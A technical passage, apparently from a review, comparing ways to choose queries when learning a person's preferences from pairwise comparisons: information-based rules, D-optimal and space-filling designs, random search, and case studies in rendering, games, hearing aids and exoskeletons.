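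To test BALD, Houlsby and colleagues used each rule to pick examples from a fixed labelled pool and measured how well the resulting model predicted the rest. The entropy rule did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, because it kept selecting points whose labels were random. On many of the real datasets it did as well as BALD, which suggests that those labels contained little noise. The two rules coincide when every plausible model is certain of its answer, because the average of h(p) is then zero, but human choices are rarely that free of noise. Over all the classification datasets, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to come close to the accuracy of the full pool. Its nearest rival, which minimised expected mistakes and had access to the test items in advance, needed a median of 1.4 more. BALD also clearly beat random selection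 on three preference datasets, but their makers had generated the "choices" by comparing numbers, so these results are little guide to how BALD handles human inconsistency.

Robotics researchers have adopted the same criterion. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, show people two robot trajectories and ask which is better. They model the valuation as a weighted sum of features, draw plausible sets of weights, and use them to calculate the mutual information. An earlier method, volume removal, sometimes failed, and mutual information gave consistently better results. Choosing queries one at a time is slow and keeps people waiting, so Biyik and colleagues generate several at once. Because the most informative queries are often similar, their method selects batches that are both informative and varied.

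### D-optimal design for comparisons

Statisticians have long chosen experiments by how precisely the results would determine a model's parameters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this to reward models. They describe each response by a list of features φ, taken from just before the network's last layer, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights β. The chance that the rater prefers response 1 depends on the features only through the difference z = φ₁ − φ₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, n comparisons give the *Fisher information matrix*

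I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where zᵀ is z written as a row, so z zᵀ is a square table of products. The matrix measures how sharply the data determine β. With many comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights have a covariance matrix close to I⁻¹.

Each pair contributes its squared feature difference times p(1 − p). The second factor is 0.25 when both sides are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Two nearly identical responses also contribute little, because their feature difference, z, is close to zero.

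With a single feature, a pair can't have both a large gap in that feature and a near 50:50 outcome, because a larger gap makes the outcome more predictable. If the feature's weight is 1, a gap of 1 contributes 0.20 to the information about that weight, and a gap of 5 contributes 0.17. The best gap is 2.4, which contributes 0.44. At that gap the better item wins 92% of the time, so a 50:50 pair isn't the most informative.

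With several features, two options can differ widely and still be almost equally appealing to the rater. Suppose each unit of gloss and each unit of brightness adds 1 to the artist's valuation. A surface with three more units of gloss and three fewer of brightness looks different from the original, but he likes both equally. His answers to such queries measure how he trades gloss against brightness. They don't show whether both weights are 1 or both are 10, because the two surfaces would tie in either case. A good set of queries therefore also needs some pairs in which he likes one surface more than the other.

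A *D-optimal design* addresses this by maximising the determinant of I. The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1/√det(I), so a larger determinant means less joint uncertainty. If the queries provide no information about some combination of weights, the determinant is zero, however precisely they measure the rest. Two related criteria are A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimality, which minimises the largest variance among the predictions. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant because it doesn't require inverting the matrix or listing the items to predict.

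The true p is unknown, so the software uses the current model's estimate. It can also add the information from earlier answers. One more pair then multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀ I⁻¹ z

and zᵀ I⁻¹ z is the variance of the predicted difference between the two responses. This is the same product, p(1 − p) · Var(d), that approximates BALD. When the model's beliefs about the weights are Gaussian, shrinking their entropy and raising the determinant are the same goal, so BALD and D-optimal design largely agree on the next query. If the software leaves out p(1 − p), it is back to a rule for numerical measurements, which spreads the feature differences widely without regard to the answers.

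### What the proofs cover

The best-known guarantee is for numerical measurements. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) consider how to place n measurements to learn the most about an unknown function. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but a system that always measures where the variance is highest collects at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the most information any n measurements could give. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that taking other measurements first never increases the information a measurement adds. It also assumes a known kernel and Gaussian noise of constant size. Under these assumptions, the variance depends only on where the system has measured, not on the results, so the system could plan every measurement in advance.

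When a rater's answers affect the next query, greedy selection by information gain is no longer guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best plan, as *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) points out. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gives a weaker guarantee for answers without errors. Greedy selection then needs at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many queries as the best plan, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, that is a factor of 7.9.

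If a rater's mistakes are independent, the software can repeat a query and take the majority answer. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) reports weaker guarantees for persistent noise, where the same query always gets the same wrong answer. The choice models here assume independent errors, but a person who misreads a surface once may well misread it again.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues, in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, tackle noisy choices directly. In their model the rater has an ideal point in a space of d dimensions and tends to prefer whichever item is closer to it. Their rule asks only about pairs with a predicted 50:50 answer and, among those, picks the one that tests the direction in which the ideal point is most uncertain. Holding p at one half removes the main objection to variance, and they prove that the information gain is then at least a certain increasing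 function of it. To reduce the uncertainty about the point to ε, the rule needs on the order of

d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (ε k²)

comparisons on average, where k measures how consistent the rater is. No rule can do better than the first term, and the second vanishes as k grows. In simulations with 40 queries about foods, the rule did about as well as the exact information gain, even when the simulated rater's noise differed from the model's.

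*Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design* (Paninski, 2005) proves that choosing each query for maximum information is, in the long run, never less efficient than drawing queries at random from a fixed distribution, and usually more so. Efficiency is measured by the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix, where smaller is better, so the information rule approaches a D-optimal design. In one example, an experimenter wants to find the threshold at which a subject can detect a faint stimulus. The more abruptly the subject's answers change from no to yes around the threshold, the greater the advantage over random stimuli. If the answers are always correct, each query halves the range in which the threshold could lie.

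The theorem requires that the true model is among the candidates, that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that some query can distinguish any two candidates. Paninski also gives two counterexamples that show what can go wrong without such conditions. In one, there are two separate thresholds, and queries about the first always have slightly higher expected information. The system therefore keeps querying the first and never learns the second, while random queries would find both. In the other, the system has to learn an endless list of unrelated values. Querying a new value is always more informative than querying an old one again, so the system never measures any of them well. Paninski suggests that occasional random queries would probably fix both problems.

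### Variance as a way to find the best item

Srinivas and colleagues themselves consider the variance rule unsuitable for finding a maximum. When sampling ends, however, the system can still return the item with the highest predicted valuation. For numerical measurements, *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) proves bounds on how far that item falls short of the best one.

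*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to choices between two items. In each round, the method selects pairs whose predicted difference has the largest variance, without using the answers from that round. When the round ends, it fits a model to those answers and discards every item that is unlikely to be the best before starting the next round.

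Ignoring the answers within a round makes the choice of pairs independent of the rater's errors, which allows tighter error bounds. Discarding weak items also helps, because the remaining pairs are closer in quality. This keeps the factor 1/[p(1 − p)] in the proof small. The factor is 4 for an even pair but more than 22,000 when the valuations differ by 10. Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal item grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores would, although a comparison carries less information. The result leaves out constant factors, which could matter a great deal to an artist with 50 clicks.

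In simulations based on Yelp reviews, with 275 restaurants and 20 users, their method beat an earlier one that uses all previous answers to pick each pair. Their method showed poor restaurants early on, then improved sharply each time it discarded items. So maximum variance can find a favourite if something else is used to decide which items are still worth asking about.

### Which uncertainty is worth removing

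A model meant to serve every purpose may do badly at the likely ones. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that BALD ignores which items the model will have to judge, so it can use queries on irrelevant ones. Their alternative, the *expected predictive information gain*, measures how much the answer to a query should reveal about the answer to another query drawn at random from those that matter. For the artist, this could mean leaving out settings his renderer can't use. But someone has to specify the relevant items, and the argument for maximum variance began with the case where nobody can specify them.

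Zhao and Jun object to D- and G-optimal designs on other grounds. These designs reduce the width of the model's uncertainty about each pair, wherever that uncertainty lies. If the plausible differences for one pair run from 2 to 6, the model already knows which item the rater prefers. If they run from −0.5 to 1 for another, it doesn't, though the range is narrower. Zhao and Jun therefore score a pair by

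(half the width of the range) − |predicted difference|

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. In their example, each of d pairs depends on its own separate parameter. One pair differs in valuation by a small amount ε and all the others by 1. A rule that looks only at width gives every pair as many queries as the hardest one needs, which takes on the order of d/ε² queries. Theirs takes d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 against 110, apart from constants and logarithms.

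Their goal is to order every pair correctly, which favours asking about close pairs. In the example, nearly all of the 110 queries go to the two items that the rater can hardly tell apart, where a mistake would matter least to him. Someone who wants accurate valuations as well as the correct order has reason to keep asking about the wide range from 2 to 6.

Every rule in this family also depends on the model that calculates the uncertainty. MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives three criteria for three different goals. All of them assume that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration, and he thought this might be their main weakness. Suppose a Gaussian process assumes that similarity extends twice as far as it really does. At a distance where the variance after one exact score should be 0.63, it calculates 0.22, so the rule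 may pass over that example. Early in a search there are too few answers to correct the assumption. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD sometimes did poorly on its first few queries, possibly for this reason, and they recommend choosing those at random.

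## The case for spreading the examples evenly

Expected improvement and maximum variance both depend on a model of the rater, and for the first dozen clicks that model is mostly assumptions. A space-filling design needs no model. The software chooses all the examples before the first click and spreads them over the whole range of every slider, so a wrong model or a mistaken early answer can't affect which examples the rater sees. The design's chance of success is also easy to work out in advance.

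### Building a Latin hypercube

Software might have two sliders, gloss and brightness, each running from 0 to 1, and be allowed to show five examples. It cuts each range into five equal slices, which divides the square of possible settings into 25 cells. It then picks five cells so that each row and each column contains exactly one, and places an example in each. Santner, Williams and Notz (2014), in *The Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, use the cells (3,5), (4,2), (2,1), (1,3) and (5,4). With the examples at the centres of their cells, the settings are (0.5, 0.9), (0.7, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7). The rater sees five levels of gloss and five of brightness. A regular grid would need 25 examples to cover the same number of levels.

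If we list the gloss slices in order from 1 to 5, we can pair them with the brightness slices in any order, so there are 5! = 120 such designs. One is the diagonal from (1,1) to (5,5), which contains no glossy dark surface and no dull bright one. A Latin hypercube guarantees coverage of each dimension separately, but not of the whole space. Santner and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the function x₁/(1 + x₂), using the five points of each design. The diagonal design gave worse predictions over most of the square, except near the diagonal itself.

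Two sliders are less likely to be strongly correlated by chance in a larger design. In a randomly drawn Latin hypercube of n examples, their correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five examples and 0.14 for fifty.

McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced the Latin hypercube design in 1979, in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (reprinted in 2000). They were studying a reactor safety program that calculates the pressure in a water-filled pipe after it ruptures. Four inputs were uncertain, and they estimated the average pressure from 16 runs. Over 50 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates was roughly a quarter as large with Latin hypercubes as with random inputs. They also proved that Latin hypercubes give an estimate at least as precise as random inputs do if, for each input, the output either always rises or always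 falls as that input increases.

The artist wants the best surface, not an average, and Santner and colleagues caution that these results don't show that a Latin hypercube is good at finding a maximum. If his valuation did rise steadily with every slider, the best surface would be in a corner, and he would have no reason to search the interior.

### Closing the gaps

One remedy is to measure distances. A *maximin* design makes the two closest examples as far apart as possible. A *minimax* design minimizes the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest example. In the five-point design above, the closest pair is 0.45 apart and no point is more than 0.51 from an example. For the diagonal, those distances are 0.28 and 0.71.

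Choosing points only for their distance from each other can leave most of them at the extremes. The maximin design for five points in a square consists of the four corners and the centre, with a smallest distance of 0.71. It tests only three levels of each slider, and four of its five examples are extreme. According to Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, maximin points typically move towards the boundary and bunch together when viewed along a single dimension. To address this, Morris and Mitchell proposed in 1995 looking for the maximin design among the Latin hypercubes only. With five points and two sliders this is easy, because there are only 120 Latin hypercubes and 14 of them reach the best distance available among them, 0.45. With fifty points there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ candidates for two sliders alone. The review *Design of Experiments for Emulations*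 (2025) reports that most studies use a heuristic search, which may miss the best design.

Lin and Tang report that when the correlations in a Gaussian process are very weak, so that each measurement gives almost no information about its neighbours, the maximin design is also D-optimal. In that case, a rule based on information would also spread the examples evenly.

*Low-discrepancy* designs start from volume. Any box with one corner at the origin should contain a share of the examples close to its share of the space, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between the two shares. The Halton sequence keeps it low with a trick. To place example number k on the first slider, write k in base 2 and mirror its digits behind the point. The number 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. The number 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 1/4, and 3 becomes 0.11, or 3/4. The second slider uses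 base 3 and the third uses base 5. For two sliders the sequence begins

(1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9), (1/8, 4/9), (5/8, 7/9)

New examples keep falling into gaps between the earlier ones, so the software can stop early or carry on. It can't always extend a Latin hypercube this way, because two examples that are in separate slices when each slider is divided into two may share a slice when it is divided into three.

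With n examples and d sliders, the discrepancy of a low-discrepancy sequence shrinks in proportion to (log n)^d / n, and that of random points in proportion to 1/√n. The sequence is therefore much more even than random points when n is large enough. But for an artist with 50 examples and six sliders, the first expression is about 72. Discrepancy can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size.

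Experimental results are mixed. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, simulated a search for a hidden target that filled 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space. Latin hypercubes found the target no more often than random points did. The Sobol sequence, a relative of Halton's, found it a few percentage points more often, mainly with between 100 and 300 examples. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017), in *Critical Hyper-Parameters*, report a larger gain from a randomised low-discrepancy design, which found good training settings for neural networks in far fewer runs than random search.

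### Reasons to ignore the answers

Nobody knows beforehand which model will describe the artist's taste. Lin and Tang recommend space-filling designs for this situation, because designs that maximise information need the kernel's parameters before there is any data to estimate them. *Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces* (2023) adds that examples from every part of the space suit many kinds of model. If the Gaussian process fits badly, the software can fit another model to the same clicks. Queries chosen by maximum variance under a bad kernel may be in the wrong places for any later model.

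A fixed design also requires no computation between questions, and the software can render every surface overnight. With a rule such as qEUBO, the rater may wait several seconds for the next query, and then longer while the renderer draws the new surfaces. If the design fixes the pairs as well as the items, many raters can work at once, because no query depends on an earlier answer.

Adaptive searches can also be misled by their own early results. *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2026) compares ways of finding the most accurate neural network that will run within tight hardware limits. A model-guided search settled early on one family of networks and then steered away from the family that contained the best one. Random search found that family in eight runs out of ten, although it wasted 74% of its budget. Its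 average accuracy was higher than the guided search's on all five types of graphics processor, by between 0.2 and 1 percentage points. The lead is small, but random search wasted most of its trials and would not have led if the guided search had kept exploring other families.

Random queries are also useful for checking a model. If the model correctly predicts 80% of the rater's choices on random pairs set aside for testing, it should do about as well on other random pairs. Pairs chosen for their uncertainty are harder than average, so testing on them would make the model look worse than it is.

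### What fifty random examples contain

Call a surface good if it is among the 5% that the artist would rate highest. A random surface fails to be good with probability 0.95, and 50 independent ones all fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The chance that at least one is good is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Bergstra and Bengio give the chance of hitting a target at least once in T random trials as 1 − (1 − v/V)^T, where v/V is the target's share of the space. The chance doesn't depend on the number of sliders or the shape of the valuation, which may have one peak or a hundred. It takes 59 examples to have a 95% chance of including a top-5% item, and 299 for a top-1% item.

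Sliders that make no difference to the rater need not increase the number of examples. Bergstra and Bengio tuned neural networks with seven settings and found that only one to four of them mattered much on any dataset, though not always the same ones. Random search needed 8 to 16 trials, while a grid with four values for each of four settings would have needed 256, most of which would have repeated values of the settings that mattered.

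A Latin hypercube does even better when only one slider matters. Suppose the artist cares only about gloss, and the good surfaces fill a band that covers 5% of the gloss range. Fifty slices are each 2% wide, so at least one lies entirely inside the band, and the design is certain to include a good surface. McKay and colleagues cite as an advantage of their method that it covers the important inputs fully, whichever they turn out to be.

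The artist still has to find the best surface among the fifty. If he always answers correctly, he can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and continue through the rest. Each comparison eliminates one surface, so he finds the best after 49. Without a model, no method can use fewer, because each of the other 49 surfaces has to be rejected at least once. This is within the 50 queries that Brochu and colleagues consider the most a user would accept.

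### Where the guarantee runs out

A surface in the top 5% may still be far from what the artist has in mind. Suppose his dislike of a surface depends on whichever slider is furthest from his ideal. With one slider, the best 5% of settings lie within 0.025 of the ideal. With six, they fill a cube with sides of 0.61, so a surface in the top 5% can be off by 0.3 on every slider at once. The settings within 0.05 of the ideal on all six sliders fill only a millionth of the space, and the chance that any of 50 random examples falls there is 0.005%.

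Fifty examples are too few to cover the space of six sliders, even if they are evenly spaced. Splitting each slider's range in half divides the space into 64 boxes, so at least 14 contain no example. Lin and Tang call it very ambitious, "if not hopeless", to cover a space of many dimensions with few points. They consider it more reasonable to cover every pair of dimensions well. One of their designs does this for four sliders with nine examples. For any two of the sliders, each cell of a three-by-three grid contains exactly one example.

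Real raters also make mistakes, which can easily eliminate the best surface when the artist keeps the winner of each comparison. Suppose the artist picks the best surface in 95% of the comparisons that include it. The number it must win depends on when it first appears but averages about 25, and it wins them all only 35% of the time. A knockout tournament also takes 49 comparisons, but the best surface is in only five or six of them and wins the tournament about 75% of the time. Under the probit model, an error rate of 5% means that the best surface leads each rival by 2.3σ. If it led them all by just one σ, it would win only about 21% of tournaments, although the artist would then lose little by getting one of the others.

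The greatest waste in a fixed design comes from ignoring the artist's earlier choices. It still presents chrome after the artist has chosen matte surfaces twenty times. This is probably why Latin hypercubes did worse than expected improvement in the 2007 user study.

### The baseline and the starting point

Random choice ignores earlier answers, so if an adaptive rule can't beat it, using those answers hasn't helped. It has no parameters to set badly, and its expected performance can be calculated from a formula. Because the trials are independent, a single experiment of 256 trials can be split into 32 experiments of eight, which shows how much of a result is due to luck. For these reasons, Bergstra and Bengio propose random choice as the natural baseline for adaptive methods. It is also the usual practice in language model training.

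How much an adaptive rule can outperform random search depends largely on how rare the target is. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) describes a search over only 32 training recipes. Of five batches of 16 random draws, three equalled or beat the best result of a carefully designed set of 16, and two equalled or beat the best result of a greedy search. This isn't surprising, since each batch had half as many draws as there were recipes. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched 12,016 candidates for inputs that cause severe failures in a model that predicts how an environment will change. With 64 queries, random search found a failure above the chosen threshold in 10.9% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound and 54.7% for the paper's own method. By Bergstra and Bengio's formula, the random result implies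 that about 0.2% of the candidates were above the threshold. The average score of the worst failure found differed much less, at 1.51 for random search and 1.57 for the best method.

Other comparisons point the same way. *When to Use Which?* (2026) finds that, for tuning software, methods with a model generally beat those without one when given around 100 trials. In *Optimal Configuration of API Resources in Cloud Native Computing* (2025), random search could sample about 5% of the options and rarely found the best one, as expected, since a random 5% contains it one time in twenty.

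Most adaptive searches begin with a few random or evenly spread examples. Before the first answer, a Gaussian process with a constant prior gives every item the same mean and variance, so neither expected improvement nor the variance of single items can be used to choose between them. Data is also needed to set the kernel's parameters. In their tutorial, Brochu and colleagues describe the usual procedure of taking a few random samples and choosing the parameters that make those results most probable. Bousquet and colleagues suggest a low-discrepancy set for the same purpose.

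How many examples to start with is less clear. Santner and colleagues cite one rule of thumb of ten examples per dimension and another, from Box and colleagues in 1978, that the first design should use no more than a quarter of the budget. With six sliders and 50 clicks, the first rule gives 60 examples and the second allows about 12 queries. The first rule comes from work with computer programs that return an exact number on every run, and a click gives much less information. The materials gallery opens with four queries, which show the artist at most eight surfaces.

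## Finding the best item or learning the whole valuation

Suppose the artist values five surfaces at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. One model estimates these values as 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, and another as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 3. The first model identifies his favourite but gives the other four surfaces the same value, and its mean squared error is 1.2. The second has a mean squared error of 0.4 and puts nine of the ten pairs in the right order, but it ranks his second choice first. The first model is better if he wants one surface, while the second is better if his studio wants to predict his opinion of a whole catalogue. Expected improvement suits the first purpose and maximum variance the second, so which method does better in a comparison depends on what the comparison measures.

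### Simulated raters

Brochu and colleagues first compared the rules on artificial valuations with two, four and six sliders. Each slider x runs from 0 to 1 and contributes

sin(x) + x/3 + sin(12x)

to the total. (With two sliders, they subtract 1 from the total and raise any negative result to zero.) The curve for a single slider has a high peak near 0.66, a lower one near 0.14 and a third at the end of the range. Two sliders therefore give nine peaks, four give 81 and six give 729, so a search can easily end on the wrong one.

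The simulated rater made no mistakes. After each of 50 queries, the researchers took the point the model predicted was best and measured how far its true valuation fell below the maximum. They ran every experiment 20 times and averaged the errors. With two sliders, expected improvement had a smaller error after 20 queries than maximum variance did after 50. With two and four sliders, expected improvement kept improving until it found the highest peak, while maximum variance soon levelled off.

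With six sliders, neither rule did well, though expected improvement came closer to the highest peak. A random point falls short of that peak by about 7.2 on average. Judging by the scale of the published plot, both rules still fell short by more than 4 after 50 queries, slightly worse than choosing the lower of the two main peaks for every slider. The rater saw at most 100 points in 50 queries, so more than 600 of the 729 peaks had no example near them.

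This error measure covers the model's fit only at its predicted best point. Brochu and colleagues chose it deliberately, and it is the right measure for an artist who wants one surface. But it favours expected improvement, which looks for the best point, and it can't show whether maximum variance produced a better model elsewhere. They knew the true valuation at every point, so they could have measured overall fit too, but their paper gives no figures for it.

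The paper is also inconsistent about which rule lost. The text calls it maximum variance, but the plot's caption describes a baseline that selects each point at random. The text is probably right, because it attributes the levelling off to choosing points to improve the fit everywhere, and that explanation makes no sense for random points. If the caption is right, the simulations did not test maximum variance.

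### Five people and 38 materials

The user study had a gallery of 38 measured materials. In each trial, a participant saw one of them as a target and had to find it by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. One image was the incumbent and the other was the rule's pick. The computer assigned a rule to each trial at random, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which rule was in use. Five people completed 50 trials with each rule. They needed 8.56 clicks on average with expected improvement (standard deviation 5.23), 17.87 with maximum variance (8.60) and 18.40 with a Latin hypercube (7.87).

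The paper reports no significance test, but these figures are enough for a rough one. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between two means is

√(SD₁²/50 + SD₂²/50)

Maximum variance and the Latin hypercube differ by 0.53 clicks with a standard error of 1.65, which is too small a difference to show which is better. Expected improvement leads maximum variance by 9.31 clicks with a standard error of 1.42, a gap of more than six standard errors.

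The trials are not independent, because five people did all 150, about 30 each. Some people are better than others at seeing small differences between materials, and everyone gets to know the images. In the worst case, ten trials by the same person with the same rule would give no more information than one, and the standard error would rise to 4.50. Even then the lead would be about two standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But five people are too few to show how much the lead varies from person to person.

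Maximum variance and the Latin hypercube did about as well as a blind search, which learns nothing from the participant. If a person views 38 images in random order, with one new image per click, they find the target after (38 + 1)/2 = 19.5 clicks on average. The average falls to 18.5 if the first query shows two new images, and to 15.9 if the four fixed opening queries count towards the total and show eight different images.

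Brochu and colleagues suspect that maximum variance did badly because it tends to pick images from the corners of the space. The design of the trials may be enough to explain the result. In their 2010 tutorial, they specify that the incumbent comes from the images already shown, so the target can first appear only when the rule picks it. Neither maximum variance nor a Latin hypercube chooses images by how likely they are to be the target. Even if the model ranked the target first among the unseen images after ten clicks, the trial would continue until the rule happened to pick it. The number of clicks therefore measures how soon each rule shows the target, and is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

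The simulations were fairer in this respect because any point could be chosen as the model's best, including one the rater had never seen. Maximum variance still lost, even though everything the model had learned could count towards that choice. For an artist who wants one surface, the simulations with two and four sliders are therefore better evidence against maximum variance than the study with people.

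The tutorial reports the same results but calls the third rule "random" and describes it as uniform sampling, though its discussion still refers to Latin hypercubes. If each pick were drawn uniformly from all 38 images, including those the participant had already seen, finding the target would take 38 clicks on average. The software must therefore have avoided most repeats, whichever description is correct.

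The task was also easier than an artist's. Participants could look at the target throughout the trial, while an artist has only an idea of what he wants, and that idea may change when he sees something unexpected. Brochu and colleagues concede that the scenario would be unrealistic as a test of the interface, but they used it to compare the rules.

### Predicting what players will do

Zook, Fruchter and Riedl (2019), in *Automatic Playtesting for Game Parameter Tuning via Active Learning*, compared similar rules on human data but measured how well the resulting model predicted new results. They built a simple game in which players dodge enemy fire, and wanted players to be hit six times in each wave of enemies. Bullet size, bullet speed and firing rate control the difficulty. The researchers collected 991 waves from 138 players with random settings. Each rule started with 30 random waves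 and selected more from this pool, and the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the selected waves. The rules chose only among waves that had already been played, so they never determined which settings a player faced.

The table gives the mean squared error of the model's predictions for waves that the researchers had set aside.

| Rule | Error after 65 waves | Error after 280 waves |
|---|---|---|
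| Random | 268 | 239 |
| Maximum variance | 233 | 228 |
| Probability of improvement | 255 | 236 |
| Expected improvement | 210 | 242 |
| Upper confidence bound | 203 | 224 |

Maximum variance beats expected improvement after 280 waves but not after 65, when expected improvement's error is 22% lower than the random rule's and maximum variance's is 13% lower. If the goal alone decided which rule wins, maximum variance should win in both columns, because the error covers waves with all kinds of settings. Zook and colleagues suggest that with several settings to tune, a rule that selects for uncertainty picks many combinations that are uncertain but bad. It needs a lot of data before its exploration helps.

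The upper confidence bound, which looks for good settings while still exploring uncertain ones, had the lowest error in both columns. But its lead over maximum variance after 280 waves was only four points, and the table gives no margins of error.

The error for expected improvement rises from 210 to 242 as the model receives more data, and the error for the upper confidence bound also rises, although more data should normally reduce error. The model's inputs include the enemies' settings but not the player's skill, so it may fit differences between players as effects of the settings. The pool is also finite, so a rule that has used up the promising waves must choose from the rest. Zook and colleagues report that every active method in their tables improved significantly on random selection, but expected improvement is slightly worse than random after 280 waves.

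Their second experiment is closer to preference learning. After each wave, players said whether the ship's controls were better or worse than the previous ones. The researchers used 416 comparisons from 47 players, and the model had to predict the answers from the ship's thrust and drag settings. The test did not include expected improvement because its goal was not to find the best controls. The score was F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. A perfect model scores 1.

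With a Gaussian process, random selection scored 0.720 after 100 comparisons and 0.773 after 200. Selecting by the entropy of the predicted answer scored 0.763 at both points, so it nearly matched 200 random comparisons with half as many but then fell behind random selection. Training several copies of the model on random parts of the data and querying where their predictions are uncertain scored 0.749 and then 0.792. Selecting the comparison expected to most reduce the variance of the model's predictions everywhere scored lowest, at 0.660 and 0.725. Zook and colleagues attribute this low score to noisy answers, since players change their minds and disagree with one another about what feels good.

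So a rule can suit the goal in principle but do badly in practice. The gain from a good choice also depended on the model. With a support vector machine as the classifier instead, random selection scored 0.684 after 100 comparisons and 0.709 after 200. Choosing points on which copies of the classifier disagreed scored 0.746 and 0.777, so 100 selected comparisons gave a higher score than 200 random ones.

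### Hearing tests and hearing aids

Hearing research includes both goals. *The implementation of efficient hearing tests using machine learning* (2019) lists studies that search for a person's best hearing-aid setting and others that map what the person can hear. Expected improvement is no use for mapping, because an audiologist needs to find the boundary between audible and inaudible at every pitch. People detect loud tones more easily than quiet ones, so a rule that maximized the chance of detection would keep playing the loudest tone.

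*Psychophysical Detection Testing with Bayesian Active Learning* models the whole detection function with a Gaussian process and queries the points where the answer should be informative. It also argues against a fixed grid, because a standard test uses six frequencies and can miss hearing loss in a narrow band between them. A space-filling design with more frequencies would reduce this risk, but it would require more questions in the regions where the person hears normally.

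*Application of Bayesian active learning* reports a test of this approach with 11 hearing-impaired people, who listened for tones in noise that had a gap, or notch, around the tone's frequency. The software always played the most informative combination of tone and noise next. In 20 to 30 minutes, it estimated the quietest audible tone at every frequency from 500 to 4,000 Hz, for nine notch widths and for notches on either side. The results agreed with those of a standard procedure at the one frequency where the researchers ran it. The study shows that choosing the most informative examples can recover a whole function in a single session, but it doesn't show how much longer random or evenly spaced tones would have taken.

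Nielsen (2015), in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, wanted to find the setting that a user likes best rather than learn the user's whole valuation, so he used expected improvement, corrected for the covariance between the new setting and the incumbent. In the study with two sliders, he drew the next setting at random, with probability proportional to its expected improvement, to keep the search from staying too close to the incumbent.

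Ten people with hearing loss took part in each of two studies. While a piece of music played, they compared two settings and moved a slider to show which they preferred and by how much. The settings varied two amplification parameters in the first study and four in the second. Each test had 30 comparisons. Afterwards, participants chose 20 times between the setting the system had found and the one prescribed from their hearing test, without knowing which was which. In the first study, eight of the ten preferred the new setting at a significance level of 0.001, which requires choosing it at least 18 times out of 20. In the second study, nine of the ten significantly preferred it.

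Nielsen did not test another rule, and his baseline, the prescribed setting, was easy to beat. If one setting in ten is better for a user than the prescribed one, 30 random settings have a 96% chance of including at least one better setting. For four of the eight successful participants in the first study, at least one test ended at the limit of the permitted range, which suggests that the prescribed setting was far from what they liked. The results show that expected improvement works for hearing aids, but not whether it works better than a rule that ignores the user's answers.

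During one woman's second test, a software fault broke the scoring formula, and the system chose the later queries more or less at random. Nielsen remarks that the system was then learning the whole function instead of optimising. The woman still strongly preferred her personalised setting, but she was only one person, and the working formula had chosen her earlier queries.

Expected improvement had one practical advantage in these studies. When its average over the possible settings falls close to zero, the model predicts that no other setting would be much better, so the system can stop. In the first study, the average stayed high for a woman who could not hear the differences between settings and for a man who kept switching between two kinds of sound. Neither preferred the setting the system suggested. For most of the others, the system found a good setting after ten to twenty comparisons,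 or five to ten minutes.

*On Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* also looks for a good hearing-aid setting, but does so by collecting the most informative comparisons. Finding the best setting and learning the whole valuation are closer goals in that work because it describes the user's preferences by a formula with a fixed set of parameters. If one of those parameters is the position of the peak, learning the parameters includes learning where the best setting is. This doesn't hold for a Gaussian process, because the valuation far from the peak can take almost any shape and gives little information about where the peak is.

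### Walking in an exoskeleton

Robotics researchers have pursued both goals with the same machine, the Atalante exoskeleton, which walks for people whose legs are paralysed. Its gait depends on settings such as step length and duration. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) describes a search for the most comfortable gait. Three people each tried 20 gaits, drawn from 15 step lengths, and the method more often chose step lengths it predicted the person would prefer. The participants later ranked gaits without knowing the model's predictions, and their rankings matched the predictions.

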